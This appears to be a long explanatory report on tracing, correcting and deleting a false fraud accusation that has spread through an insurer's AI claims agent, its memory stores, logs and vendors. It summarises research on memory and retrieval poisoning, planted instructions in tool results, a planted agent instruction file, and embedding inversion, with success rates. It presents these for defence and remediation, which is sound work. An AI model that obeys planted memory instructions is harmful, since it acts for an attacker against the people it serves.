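Here r(i) is record number i, and h(i) is the fingerprint after adding it. Suppose r(1) is the memory search, r(2) the context, r(3) the referral and r(4) the message to the fraud team. The log service combines a fixed starting value, h(0), with r(1) to get h(1), then combines h(1) with r(2) to get h(2), and continues to h(4). If an employee later removes one mention of fraud from r(2), h(2), h(3) and h(4) all change. Anyone who saved the original h(4) can recalculate the chain and find that the new h(4) doesn't match.

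The insurer needs its own saved copy of the latest fingerprint because somebody who controls the entire log can change r(2) and recalculate every later fingerprint, so that the new chain is consistent. The insurer should collect the fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour, and store it where the log service can't change it.

Checking one record against the latest fingerprint in a chain means working through all the records after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The log service fingerprints each record, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Eight records give eight fingerprints, then four, two and one. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the service supplies the fingerprint of record 4, the joint fingerprint of records 1 and 2, and the joint fingerprint of records 5 to 8. The insurer combines these with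 the fingerprint of record 3 and checks that the result matches the root it saved.

In a Merkle tree, proving that a log of eight records contains a particular record takes three fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one of a million records therefore needs about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints, in a log of 10,000 entries. A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order.

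Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which changes each method detects by editing, deleting and swapping records at ten places in a log of 10,000 simulated actions. Ordinary logs revealed none of the changes. A hash chain revealed every swap, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed changes to the final record because no later fingerprint depended on it. Merkle trees over batches of 100 records revealed every change, but could not show whether someone had kept two complete versions of the log and given each to a different company. To detect that, the researchers published the trees' roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

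The full recorder took about 48 microseconds for a typical action. At the assumed prices, publishing the roots for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The insurer probably doesn't need a blockchain. The main advantage of a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust, but companies that already have contracts can agree to exchange roots or use a time-stamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such arrangements may be cheaper and simpler. However, the customer is not a party to those contracts, and a public root would let her own expert check the records the insurer gave her without trusting the insurer's copy of the root.

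### What an intact log cannot show

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed a record since it entered the log. If the memory service never logged the change from "possible fraud, not confirmed" to "history of fraud", the log will still pass that check. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it. They suggest running the part that forwards tool calls on protected hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they haven't built this.

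The method doesn't detect lies or mistakes either. If a tool server logs a price it never sent, the chain preserves the false entry. With the fraud note, the log may prove that the agent read the accusation on a particular day, and a careless reader could take that as evidence that the accusation was true.

Comparing both sides of each exchange helps find omissions. The platform logs that it sent a request, and the tool server logs that it received one. If the platform also numbers its requests to each vendor, a jump from 41 to 43 shows the record of request 42 is missing. The comparison fails if both companies omit the same event, or if the event took place inside one company, as the summarizing did.

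A missing approval record is especially hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody approved the referral or that nobody logged the approval. Nian and colleagues call distinguishing these cases an open problem and suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a task. Another problem they list as unsolved is how several companies, each with a reliable but partial trace, could reach a joint finding without any of them holding the whole record.

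### Investigating when records are missing

Nian and colleagues report a method in which each agent's model slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate from the text itself which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored between 21% and 25%, while the alternatives reached at most about 4%.

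This method could in principle show that the memory service's model, rather than a clerk, wrote "history of fraud". But three words are probably too few to contain a detectable pattern, and the vendor must have built in the key beforehand. The method also can't show whether an agent followed a rule or whether somebody altered a log.

A victim with no contract has a harder problem, because she may not know whose agent harmed her. For example, an unknown agent might flood a repair shop with messages. The shop can see the messages, and the agent's model provider has logs that identify the account, but the provider doesn't know which session to look at. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for matching the messages to the account. An authorized investigator, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts a marker in something the agent will read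 and notes the time. The investigator then asks model providers to search their logs for the marker within moments of that time.

The simplest marker is a unique reference code. When operators were not trying to hide, searches recovered every code the researchers had placed in conversations and in test websites' responses. An operator who wants to hide can destroy the code by rewriting incoming text. For such cases, the researchers used combinations of five features, such as a caller's mood and topic, and counted a session as a match if it contained at least three or four of them.

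This method found about 96% of marked conversations and 97% of marked web pages, but it also matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were reading web pages at the time, the provider would get about 1,060 false matches. A match at that setting is only a lead and doesn't justify closing someone's account. When an operator knew the list of possible features and rewrote any it found, detection in conversations fell to 19%.

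If a trace identifier is missing, the insurer can match records by their text instead. Chocron and colleagues point out that any long passage can serve as a marker if it is unique within the time searched. The model provider could search its records from the minutes around the referral for a sentence from the customer's message. This won't work if the insurer has bought zero data retention, because the provider won't have kept the message.

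### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record, so a company might argue that it only needs to log tool names and times, not the text the model read. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article also doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

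Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to do so. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance, including insurers, keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

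Keeping logs for six months would be long enough for a complaint on day 20, but both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. Zhang argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider in charge of the log, which doesn't fit people who run agents on their own computers. That assumption also fits poorly when six vendors each keep part of the log. If the tool server deletes its log after 7 days, the insurer may have met its own duty and still be unable to reconstruct the step. The system's provider could use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to require the tool server's operator to keep its logs longer.

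These duties take effect in December 2027, with the other rules for listed high-risk uses, and probably won't cover car claims. An insurer that also uses its agent to price health insurance will need the logs for that work, and may find it simpler to keep the same kind for car claims.

### The privacy cost of a full log

A log detailed enough to explain the referral is another large store of personal data. Agent platforms often resend earlier text at every step. If the fraud note enters the context at the start of a task with six model calls, a log of full contexts will contain six copies of it. The platform can instead store the note once and put its fingerprint in the six entries. A plain fingerprint doesn't hide a short, predictable text, because anyone can fingerprint phrases such as "history of fraud" and look for a match. Mixing a secret random value into the calculation prevents this.

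Encryption can limit who reads the stored text. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues can encrypt each action with a separate key, so the insurer could show an auditor three records out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The protection is weaker if a court orders the insurer to hand over the key for a whole batch, because anyone with that key can derive the key to each record in the batch. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimization, the legal principle that companies should hold no more personal data than they need. They offer no tested way to reconcile the two.

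The trace identifier also creates a risk, because two vendors that compare logs can use it to combine what they know. The company that prices car doors could connect its photographs with another vendor's record of the alleged fraud. W3C considers this kind of risk more theoretical than practical. The agent platform can reduce it by starting a new trace for each outside vendor and keeping a private list of which identifiers belong together. The vendors then can't use the identifier to join their records, but the insurer can still join them using the list, provided the platform keeps it for as long as the logs. W3C warns that restarting traces too often makes them less useful.

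## Correcting false or planted information that guides the agent

The insurer uses the joined records to trace the accusation to the claim file, where a clerk had attached another woman's fraud record to the customer because the two share a name. Rewriting that note takes a minute, but the accusation is also in the agent's memory, in both a summary and the line about the referral. The platform may also hold it in a cache, a store of recent answers reused to save time. The fraud team has received it, and the company that prices car doors may have too.

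### The correction in order

The insurer first has to confirm that it has found the source of the accusation and not another copy. If it corrects only the summary in memory, the memory service could extract the accusation again the next time the agent reads the claim file. The trace of the earlier policy session should identify the source document. If that trace has expired, an employee has to search every store for the wording and work out which entry came first.

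The insurer should then withdraw every known copy from use, even before it has decided what is true. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs that withdraw the affected items first with repairs that leave them in service. Without withdrawal, the agent could still use every affected item until the repair ended. Withdrawal nearly doubled the repair time, but the delay is worth accepting when the agent might handle the customer's next claim at any moment.

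Taking an item out of use means keeping it out of the model's context. If the insurer only adds the word "disputed", the model still reads the accusation and may act on it. Moving the item to a separate store for investigators keeps it away from the model and preserves the evidence of why the agent referred the claim.

Next the insurer changes the note. Deleting it may not be enough, because that leaves the agent without the correct information. In a test *MemShift* (2026) reports on definitions that had changed, the memory system Mem0 answered only 25% to 31% of the affected questions correctly after the researchers deleted the outdated memories. An empty record would do less harm here, since most customers have no fraud note, but another clerk could confuse the two women again. The insurer should therefore record that it has checked the customer's identity. It should leave the word "fraud"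 out of that entry, because a later summary could drop the "no" from "no history of fraud".

The hardest step is finding everything that came from the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, permissions, cached plans and outputs sent elsewhere among the things to check. It also points out that recovery covers only the derived items that someone has found. The insurer could most easily miss a rule in procedural memory about asking for extra proof, because the rule names no customer.

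The insurer then tells the other holders, starting with the fraud team because it may be about to act. It should ask each to confirm the correction in writing.

Finally, the insurer reruns the claim in a test mode that can't send messages or payments. One clean run proves little, because an error that still occurs in 10% of runs would be missed about 12% of the time in 20 runs (0.9 to the 20th power) and about 4% of the time in 30. Someone also has to check what the agent retrieved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can complete a task successfully while a deleted fact still affects its answer. For example, it might approve the claim but ask this customer for more photographs than it asks of others.

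### How a stale memory restores the error

If the insurer corrects only the claim file on Monday, the error can return when the customer asks about her claim on Thursday. The platform retrieves the corrected file, but the memory service still returns "history of fraud" and the line about the first referral. With one correct document and two mentions of fraud, the model sends the claim to the fraud team again. The memory service saves a line about the second referral, and an employee on the fraud team copies the agent's reason into the claim file. The file is now wrong again, and because the new entry has a different date and author, it looks like independent evidence.

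*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how outdated conclusions in an agent's memory affect its answers after the underlying facts are corrected. The agent, an assistant for a fictional supply chain, received 24 facts, six of them wrong, in each of 50 runs. It answered questions as the facts arrived and saved its conclusions. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. The agent answered 90.7% of 462 test questions correctly when they left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they removed it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the drop came from what the conclusion said, not from the extra text.

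Current memory products do little to prevent this. Zhao and colleagues tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, on two sets of agent tasks. After a correction at the source, between 76.5% and 90.1% of the affected items remained available to the agent. The systems can prioritize newer information when they search, but none withdraws what it derived from the old information.

### Recording what came from what

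The remedy in *MEMOREPAIR* depends on provenance. When a source changes, the software follows the recorded links and withdraws everything derived from it. If the links are complete, no affected item stays in use, by design. In the experiments, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use when 1% of the links were missing, and 61.8% did when 5% were missing. A missing link near the source can hide everything derived further along.

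In the insurer's case, the crucial link is between the claim document and the summary, and only a contract would oblige the memory service to record it.

Rebuilding the withdrawn items is also difficult. After corrections, the software could restore only 45% of the items it considered repairable on one set of tasks and 33% on the other. Attempting every repair raised this to 49% and 36%. The rest stayed out of use, so the agent lost some useful memories along with the false ones. That loss is acceptable to a customer wrongly accused of fraud, but it might not be to a deployer correcting a postcode.

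Not every derived item needs repair, however. Suppose the insurer's rule is to refer any claim with at least two of four warning signs, and the file shows three: a fraud history, a recent change of policy and an unusually high estimate. In symbols, the agent refers the claim if

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2

and the file has x = (1, 1, 1, 0). Removing the fraud history leaves two signs, so the referral stands.

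The referral depends on the fraud history, even though no single sign was decisive. Software that linked the referral only to decisive facts would record no links at all. If the policy change later turned out to be an error too, the referral should be withdrawn, but the software would have no link to find it by.

Chae and colleagues propose recording a "certificate", a set of facts that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other facts are. Here the fraud history and the policy change would be enough. If either one changes, the agent works out the conclusion again from all four signs and records a new certificate. If only the estimate changes, it can keep the conclusion. They proved that this keeps every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts, as long as the agent applies the rules correctly and the rules and links between facts stay fixed.

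In tests, a language model chose which facts had materially supported each conclusion. In chains five conclusions deep, it recorded only about half of the full ancestry, but its links led to 95% to 100% of the outdated conclusions. The same number of links chosen at random led to about two thirds. Selective links also cut the number of conclusions the agent had to rework by 44% to 57%.

This is of limited use to the insurer because an agent told to refer "suspicious" claims follows no exact rule, so nobody can prove that a set of facts forces its conclusion. A certificate also protects only decisions, not the wording of records. If the other two signs still justify the referral but its stored explanation mentions a fraud history, the customer is still entitled to have the explanation corrected.

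### Rolling the agent back

Once the agent has acted on a false memory, the insurer may also want to undo the affected work. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of doing this on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Some of the faulty memories were planted, some were outdated, some belonged to a different person, and some came from a distorted summary, as in the insurer's case. The researchers identified the faulty memories for every method.

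Their own method deletes the faulty memories and traces what relied on them. It keeps anything with independent support and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. The researchers then asked the last question again with the repaired memory to see whether the failure returned. The fourth column below combines their two results.

| Repair | Correct after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Correct both times | Model calls per case |
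|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model judge which steps to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace the links and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace the links and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Selective repair produced the most correct answers at first, but rerunning nearly everything produced the most lasting repair. For a single disputed claim, 24 model calls cost very little, so the insurer should rerun nearly everything. The savings from selective repair matter more to a vendor that has to repair thousands of customers' records overnight.

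One reason to be cautious about selective repair is that its test of independent support is lenient. It keeps a derived item if even one of its sources is unaffected, and it kept 141 of 143 candidate memories. Chae and colleagues object that this test wrongly keeps conclusions that needed two facts together when only one of those facts is unaffected. The line about the customer's referral might also survive, because it rests partly on her genuine message about the car door.

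Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their method needs an agent that records every link as it works, and it can't undo what has already happened outside the agent. If the insurer has written to the customer about a fraud investigation, someone has to send a correction. Rollback across several organizations is less developed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that existing work on keeping memory consistent almost all covers single agents. It found no test of how to undo a tool's changes after the permission for the original action has lapsed.

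### How far a planted entry spreads

If someone planted the fraud note deliberately, the insurer also has to find out what else they planted. Papers from 2024, including *PoisonedRAG* and *AgentPoison*, showed that a few planted texts could steer a system that searches a large collection. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran those attacks and several others on five collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Five planted texts per question produced the response the attacker wanted in 69% to 100% of cases. The size of the collection gave little protection because the attacker had written the texts for particular questions.

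Zhang and colleagues also built a tool to trace a wrong answer to its source. It ranks texts by similarity to the question and has a model answer from one small batch at a time, until enough batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each remaining text by its similarity to the question, by how well it predicts the question's wording, and by how likely it makes the wrong answer. The average of the three scores separates planted texts from ordinary ones. After the researchers removed the texts it identified, the attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases. But the method depends on a user reporting a wrong answer, and it looks for texts that somebody tuned to a question, so it may miss a clerk's honest mistake.

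Agent memory can carry a planted instruction into later tasks. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) showed this in *MemoryDojo*, using 155 task sequences and five memory systems. They added one malicious instruction to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. When a sequence stayed within one kind of work, such as banking, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the instruction for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

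The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then obeyed in no more than 5% of later tasks, but with one memory system it still obeyed at least once in 45% of the sequences. A low rate per task can therefore mislead a deployer whose agent handles thousands of tasks.

With the unrefined instruction, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one item that the memory system had written or altered after the original entry. An insurer that deleted only the original entry would have left those copies behind.

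*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler attack, in which a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user. Once the memory was in the context, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks, but in only 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. Including attempts that failed before that point, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. A false fraud history fits this pattern because it looks like useful background to a claim.

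Filters against malicious instructions don't solve the problem. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences fail to cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Tracking where each memory came from helps more. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven recovery procedures. Removing every entry from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64, while scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036. All the automatic procedures failed when the false text was part of a legitimate memory from a trusted source. This is true of the fraud note, which is inside a real claim file, so a person has to review it.

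### What the customer can demand under the GDPR

Article 16 of the GDPR entitles the customer to have inaccurate data about her corrected without undue delay. As with access requests, the deadline is normally one month, which can be extended by up to two months for a complex request. She can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own. She needs this right for the line about the referral because that line is literally true but leaves out context. The addition would explain that the suspicion rested on a confusion of names.

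Article 18 lets her restrict the use of disputed data while the insurer checks them. The insurer may still store the data, but it needs her consent for any other use except legal claims, the protection of another person's rights or important public interests. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. She can also ask for restriction instead of erasure if the insurer used the data unlawfully, or if she needs them for a legal claim. This eases the conflict between correcting the agent and preserving the evidence, because the insurer can keep the note without letting the agent read it.

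The AEPD counts restriction among the rights that an agent's memory must support. In practice, the platform must be able to exclude a single disputed item from every search, and the memory service must not merge it into another item until the dispute ends.

Under Article 19, the insurer must tell each recipient about a correction, restriction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the customer asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. Recipients include the insurer's processors as well as other controllers. But the article doesn't require recipients to reply, so the insurer may never learn whether they corrected anything. The insurer should therefore require confirmation in its contracts with them.

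### Instructions and tools that the GDPR does not reach

These rights cover only personal data, and much of what guides an agent isn't personal data. The customer can't use Article 16 to change the insurer's instructions, a misleading tool description or the rule about extra proof in procedural memory. The rule came from her claim, but it contains nothing about her, and the people it now inconveniences don't know it exists.

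The GDPR's security duty covers such items indirectly, since a company that handles personal data has to protect its systems from tampering. But the duty doesn't give individuals a right to have a particular instruction changed. If a tool description is wrong, the insurer can rely on its contract with the operator or stop using the tool. The contract needs to require the operator to correct a faulty description promptly, tell customers when the faulty version was in use, and keep that version for investigators.

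An attack in October 2026 shows why these items need the same careful order of correction. Someone planted an instruction file for an agent, and the attack registered a tool server with the agent, so deleting the file was not enough to stop it. After such an attack, a deployer has to compare the agent's tools, permissions and stored instructions with the last version a person approved, remove anything nobody can account for, and replace any passwords or keys the agent could have exposed. Data protection law might not require any of this if the agent handled no personal data.

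### How credit bureaus and lenders correct a record

American companies have corrected records shared between companies for more than fifty years. Credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion compile reports on people's borrowing from data that lenders and other companies supply. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns someone down because of a report must tell them. The notice must say that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, according to the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

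When a consumer disputes an item, the credit bureau has five business days to notify the company that supplied it. The supplier must investigate and report back, and the bureau must finish within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. If nobody can verify the item, the bureau must delete or change it. A supplier that finds that its data is wrong must also notify every other nationwide bureau it sent the data to. The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is accurate, and must tell the consumer within five business days of doing so.

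The law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013), describes an FTC study of how often credit reports were wrong. With an assistant's help, 1,001 volunteers checked their reports, and 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. Those volunteers disputed the errors, and the FTC compared their old reports and scores with the new ones. One in five of all the volunteers got a correction, so the dispute process worked at least partly for most people who used it. About 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms for a loan or insurance.

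The procedure worked less well for the remaining disputes. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC went back to 121 people whose disputes had not led to a full correction. Most still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong, insideARM reported, although they may have been mistaken. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US regulator, sued Experian, alleging that it accepted suppliers' answers to disputes uncritically and that deleted errors came back under a new supplier's name.

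Several parts of this system would suit agents. A notice after the referral would have told the customer they had something to dispute. A separate deadline for each company would keep the request from waiting in a vendor's support queue. The rule on restoring deleted items would address the stale-memory problem, since it could require a memory service to alert the insurer before saving a corrected accusation again.

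That last duty would be harder for a memory service than for a bureau. Bureaus exchange standard fields, such as account numbers and balances, while a memory service would have to recognize that "previous claim irregularities" repeats the accusation "history of fraud". It would therefore have to keep some record of the accusation.

The supplier's investigation needs more adaptation. A lender can check a disputed debt against its own accounts, but the memory service can check its summary only against the conversation it summarizes, and could truthfully report that the two match. So the dispute has to reach someone at the insurer who can establish which of the two women committed the fraud.

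## Deleting personal data from every store

Suppose the insurer establishes that the other woman committed the fraud, and corrects its agent. The customer may still want the accusation deleted, because the old wording remains in logs, backups and earlier versions of her file. To remove it, the insurer needs other companies to delete it from computers they run. The insurer may also need some of those records to explain what happened to her.

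### The right to erasure and its exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their data erased on any of six grounds, but inaccuracy isn't one of them. The customer would have to argue that the insurer no longer needs the note, or that keeping it is unlawful because the GDPR requires companies to hold accurate data. The other four grounds are withdrawn consent, a successful objection, a legal duty to erase, and data collected online from a child with consent.

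The right also has five exceptions, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists as free expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. The insurer might rely on two of them. Financial law may require it to keep claim records for years, and it may need the note to defend itself if the customer sues. But each exception covers only the data necessary for its purpose, so a duty to keep the claim file doesn't justify keeping a summary of it in the agent's memory.

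The insurer must erase the data "without undue delay". Article 12(3) separately gives it one month, or three in complex cases, to tell the customer what it has done. It must explain any extension within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

Article 28(3)(g) applies only when the service ends. The processor must then delete or return all the personal data, as the controller chooses, and delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. If a customer requests deletion during the contract, the insurer relies on the processor's duties to follow instructions and to help with people's requests. These duties also bind any sub-processors.

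The GDPR sets no separate deadline for each company in this chain. If the insurer, the agent platform and the memory service each take a week to forward the request, three weeks of the month will have passed before the company that stores the data receives it. A vendor that is a controller for its own copies, as a model provider may be for its monitoring records, doesn't have to follow the insurer's instruction, so the customer would have to send it her own request.

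The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) describes the chain more explicitly. A business that receives a valid deletion request must tell its service providers and contractors to delete the data too, and they must tell their own providers and contractors to do the same. The business must also notify companies to which it sold or disclosed the data for their own use, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It has 45 days, which it can extend once by another 45. The rules let the business leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or uses it commercially.

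California's deletion right has had a large gap because it covers only data that a business collected from the person herself. It would not cover an accusation bought from a fraud database. A law signed in September 2026 closes the gap from January 2027, according to *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), a release from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. The CCPA exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a car insurer holds, so these rules are useful to the insurer mainly as a model for its contracts.

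### Caches and memories

The shortest-lived copies are in caches. Model providers often save the calculations for the opening part of a prompt to avoid repeating them when a later prompt starts the same way. These calculations usually expire within minutes or hours, so the insurer can wait. A cache of finished answers on the agent platform may last much longer, and somebody has to clear it.

Deleting a memory can take more than removing one record. Many databases only mark the record as deleted and hide it from searches until a later clean-up. A service that lets customers restore earlier versions of a memory, which helps with correction, also has to delete those versions. If the service keeps the original conversation, it may extract the same memory again. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods for agent memory and lists turning storage off among its other measures.

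Summaries are harder, because a summary may mix the accusation with facts the insurer needs. Editing out the word "fraud" could leave "referred to the special investigations team", which implies the same thing. It is safer to delete the whole summary and have the service write a new one from sources that no longer include the note.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), published in November, tested whether deletion works in five consumer products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two people and gave each about 83 personal facts, unusual enough that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess them. In some accounts, the facts came up during ordinary conversations. In others, the researchers pasted in text that contained the facts and words such as "remember", as a forwarded email might.

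They then deleted the chat history and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each fact, both directly and with indirect prompts, such as a task that required the fact or an urgent demand to complete a sentence. The table shows the share of answers that still revealed the fact.

| Agent | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, indirect prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, indirect prompts |
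|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

The facts that came back included health conditions, drug use and self-harm. In an earlier round, the researchers deleted only the chat history, and ChatGPT revealed the fact in 35.0% of answers to direct questions about ordinary chats. Also deleting the saved memories therefore removed only about a quarter of these disclosures. Copilot's rate barely changed for ordinary chats, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% for pasted text. Outsiders can't easily explain this difference because the companies don't publish how their products' memory works.

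Lucky guesses probably don't explain ChatGPT's 27% rate, even though some of the recovered facts, such as a job promotion, are common enough to guess. Gemini and Claude scored near zero, so ChatGPT would have to guess much more freely than they do. The short wait is a bigger limitation, because providers may take weeks to finish a deletion. A test after two days shows that the product still used the data, but not that the company kept it permanently. The study also covered only two invented people and free accounts, and business products may behave differently.

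A user who deletes every memory she can see may leave behind more than half of what a chatbot has kept about her. In the study, ChatGPT had kept 81% of the facts after ordinary chats, but its memory page displayed only 40%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of what they had kept. Some facts may also have already left the product. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails, it revealed 59 of the 83 facts to an outside recipient at least once.

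The insurer could test its memory service the same way. It could create a fictional customer with an unusual detail in her records, delete those records, and ask the agent about her two days later and again after the vendor's stated deletion period.

### Embeddings, logs and backups

The retrieval-store host makes documents searchable by converting each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "suspicious claims" can find a note about fraud. People can't read an embedding, so a company might be tempted to treat it as anonymous and keep it after deleting the text.

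*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can reconstruct a secret text from its stolen embedding. The attacker starts with a rough guess at the text and embeds it with the same model. A second model, trained for the purpose, compares this embedding with the stolen one and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats this until the two embeddings are almost identical.

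The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word), and a fraud note of one or two sentences is about that long. It also recovered 89% of patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover, and adding a little random noise to the embeddings defeated the basic attack without making searches much worse. The attacker also needs to be able to run the same embedding model, though later research has extracted sensitive information from embeddings without that access.

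The insurer should therefore treat the embedding of a personal note as personal data and have it deleted with the text. Many search indexes link each embedding to its neighbours, and removing one would break those links, so the software hides the entry and erases the embedding only when it next rebuilds the index. The insurer should ask how often rebuilds happen.

Logs are designed to make deletion difficult, because an employee who can remove an entry can also hide a mistake. In a tamper-evident log, removing an entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. The log service can store the text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the text can be deleted without breaking the chain. It can also encrypt each entry with a separate key and destroy that key when the entry must be deleted. This makes the text unreadable in every copy of the log, including backups, provided nobody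 has kept a copy of the key.

Backups are copies of a whole system that let a company recover after a failure or an attack. Changing one record inside a backup may damage the rest, and the EDPB accepts that editing or deleting data in one isn't always advisable. In that case, it wants companies to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again whenever they restore a backup. The insurer therefore has to keep a list of what it deleted, which should contain record numbers but not the word "fraud".

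### Data used for training

If a vendor has trained a model on the customer's file, deleting the file doesn't remove its effect on the model's weights. Most training examples leave no text that anyone could extract, but models do reproduce some passages, especially ones repeated in the training data. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, try to remove one example's influence from the existing weights, but they aren't yet reliable. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, the ICO has acknowledged that erasure may not be possible without retraining or deleting the model.

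Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A regulator is unlikely to order the deletion of a general-purpose model over one insurance file. The insurer can best protect its customers by forbidding vendors to train on customer data, and by checking whether its own staff have used claim files to fine-tune a smaller model.

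### How companies handle erasure requests

In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities investigated how companies and public bodies handle erasure requests, and 764 organizations responded. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The authorities that carried out formal investigations generally found that organizations had good reason when they refused requests.

The EDPB's report on the exercise describes further trouble finding the data and removing them completely. Seventeen authorities criticized missing or incomplete procedures. One organization assumed that the right to erasure didn't cover emails, and some closed a person's account but kept the associated data. Half of the authorities had concerns about backups, which many organizations excluded from deletion without giving a reason. Some organizations tried to anonymize the data instead of deleting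 them, but only masked part of a record or replaced names with codes.

These results may make the average organization look better than it is. The authorities contacted 7,943 organizations, and the report suggests that some didn't reply because they had no procedure to describe. Most of those that answered had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures were largely untested. An organization that uses an agent also has to search embeddings and machine-written summaries for personal data.

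A few organizations have practices that the insurer could copy. Some use software that records each deletion, which would give the insurer proof from each vendor. Others send fake requests to their own staff to check whether they follow the procedure. The insurer could send one through all six vendors.

### A deletion timeline for the insurer

The days in this timeline are illustrative and assume that the insurer forwards the request to all its vendors at once and blocks the agent from reading the accusation on the same day. The retrieval-store host keeps backups for 28 days, and the log service keeps entries for 90. The last column lists some of the periods that large vendors publish.

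| Day | What happens | Where the accusation remains | Published vendor periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The customer's request arrives | Everywhere | – |
| 3 | The insurer forwards the request | Everywhere, but the agent can't read it | – |
| 4 | The memory service deletes the summary and the line about the referral | Retrieval store, backups, logs | OpenAI keeps hosted conversations, and Anthropic keeps transcripts of hosted agents, until the customer deletes them |
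| 10 | The retrieval-store host deletes the note and its embedding | Backups, logs | OpenAI keeps hosted document stores until the customer deletes them |
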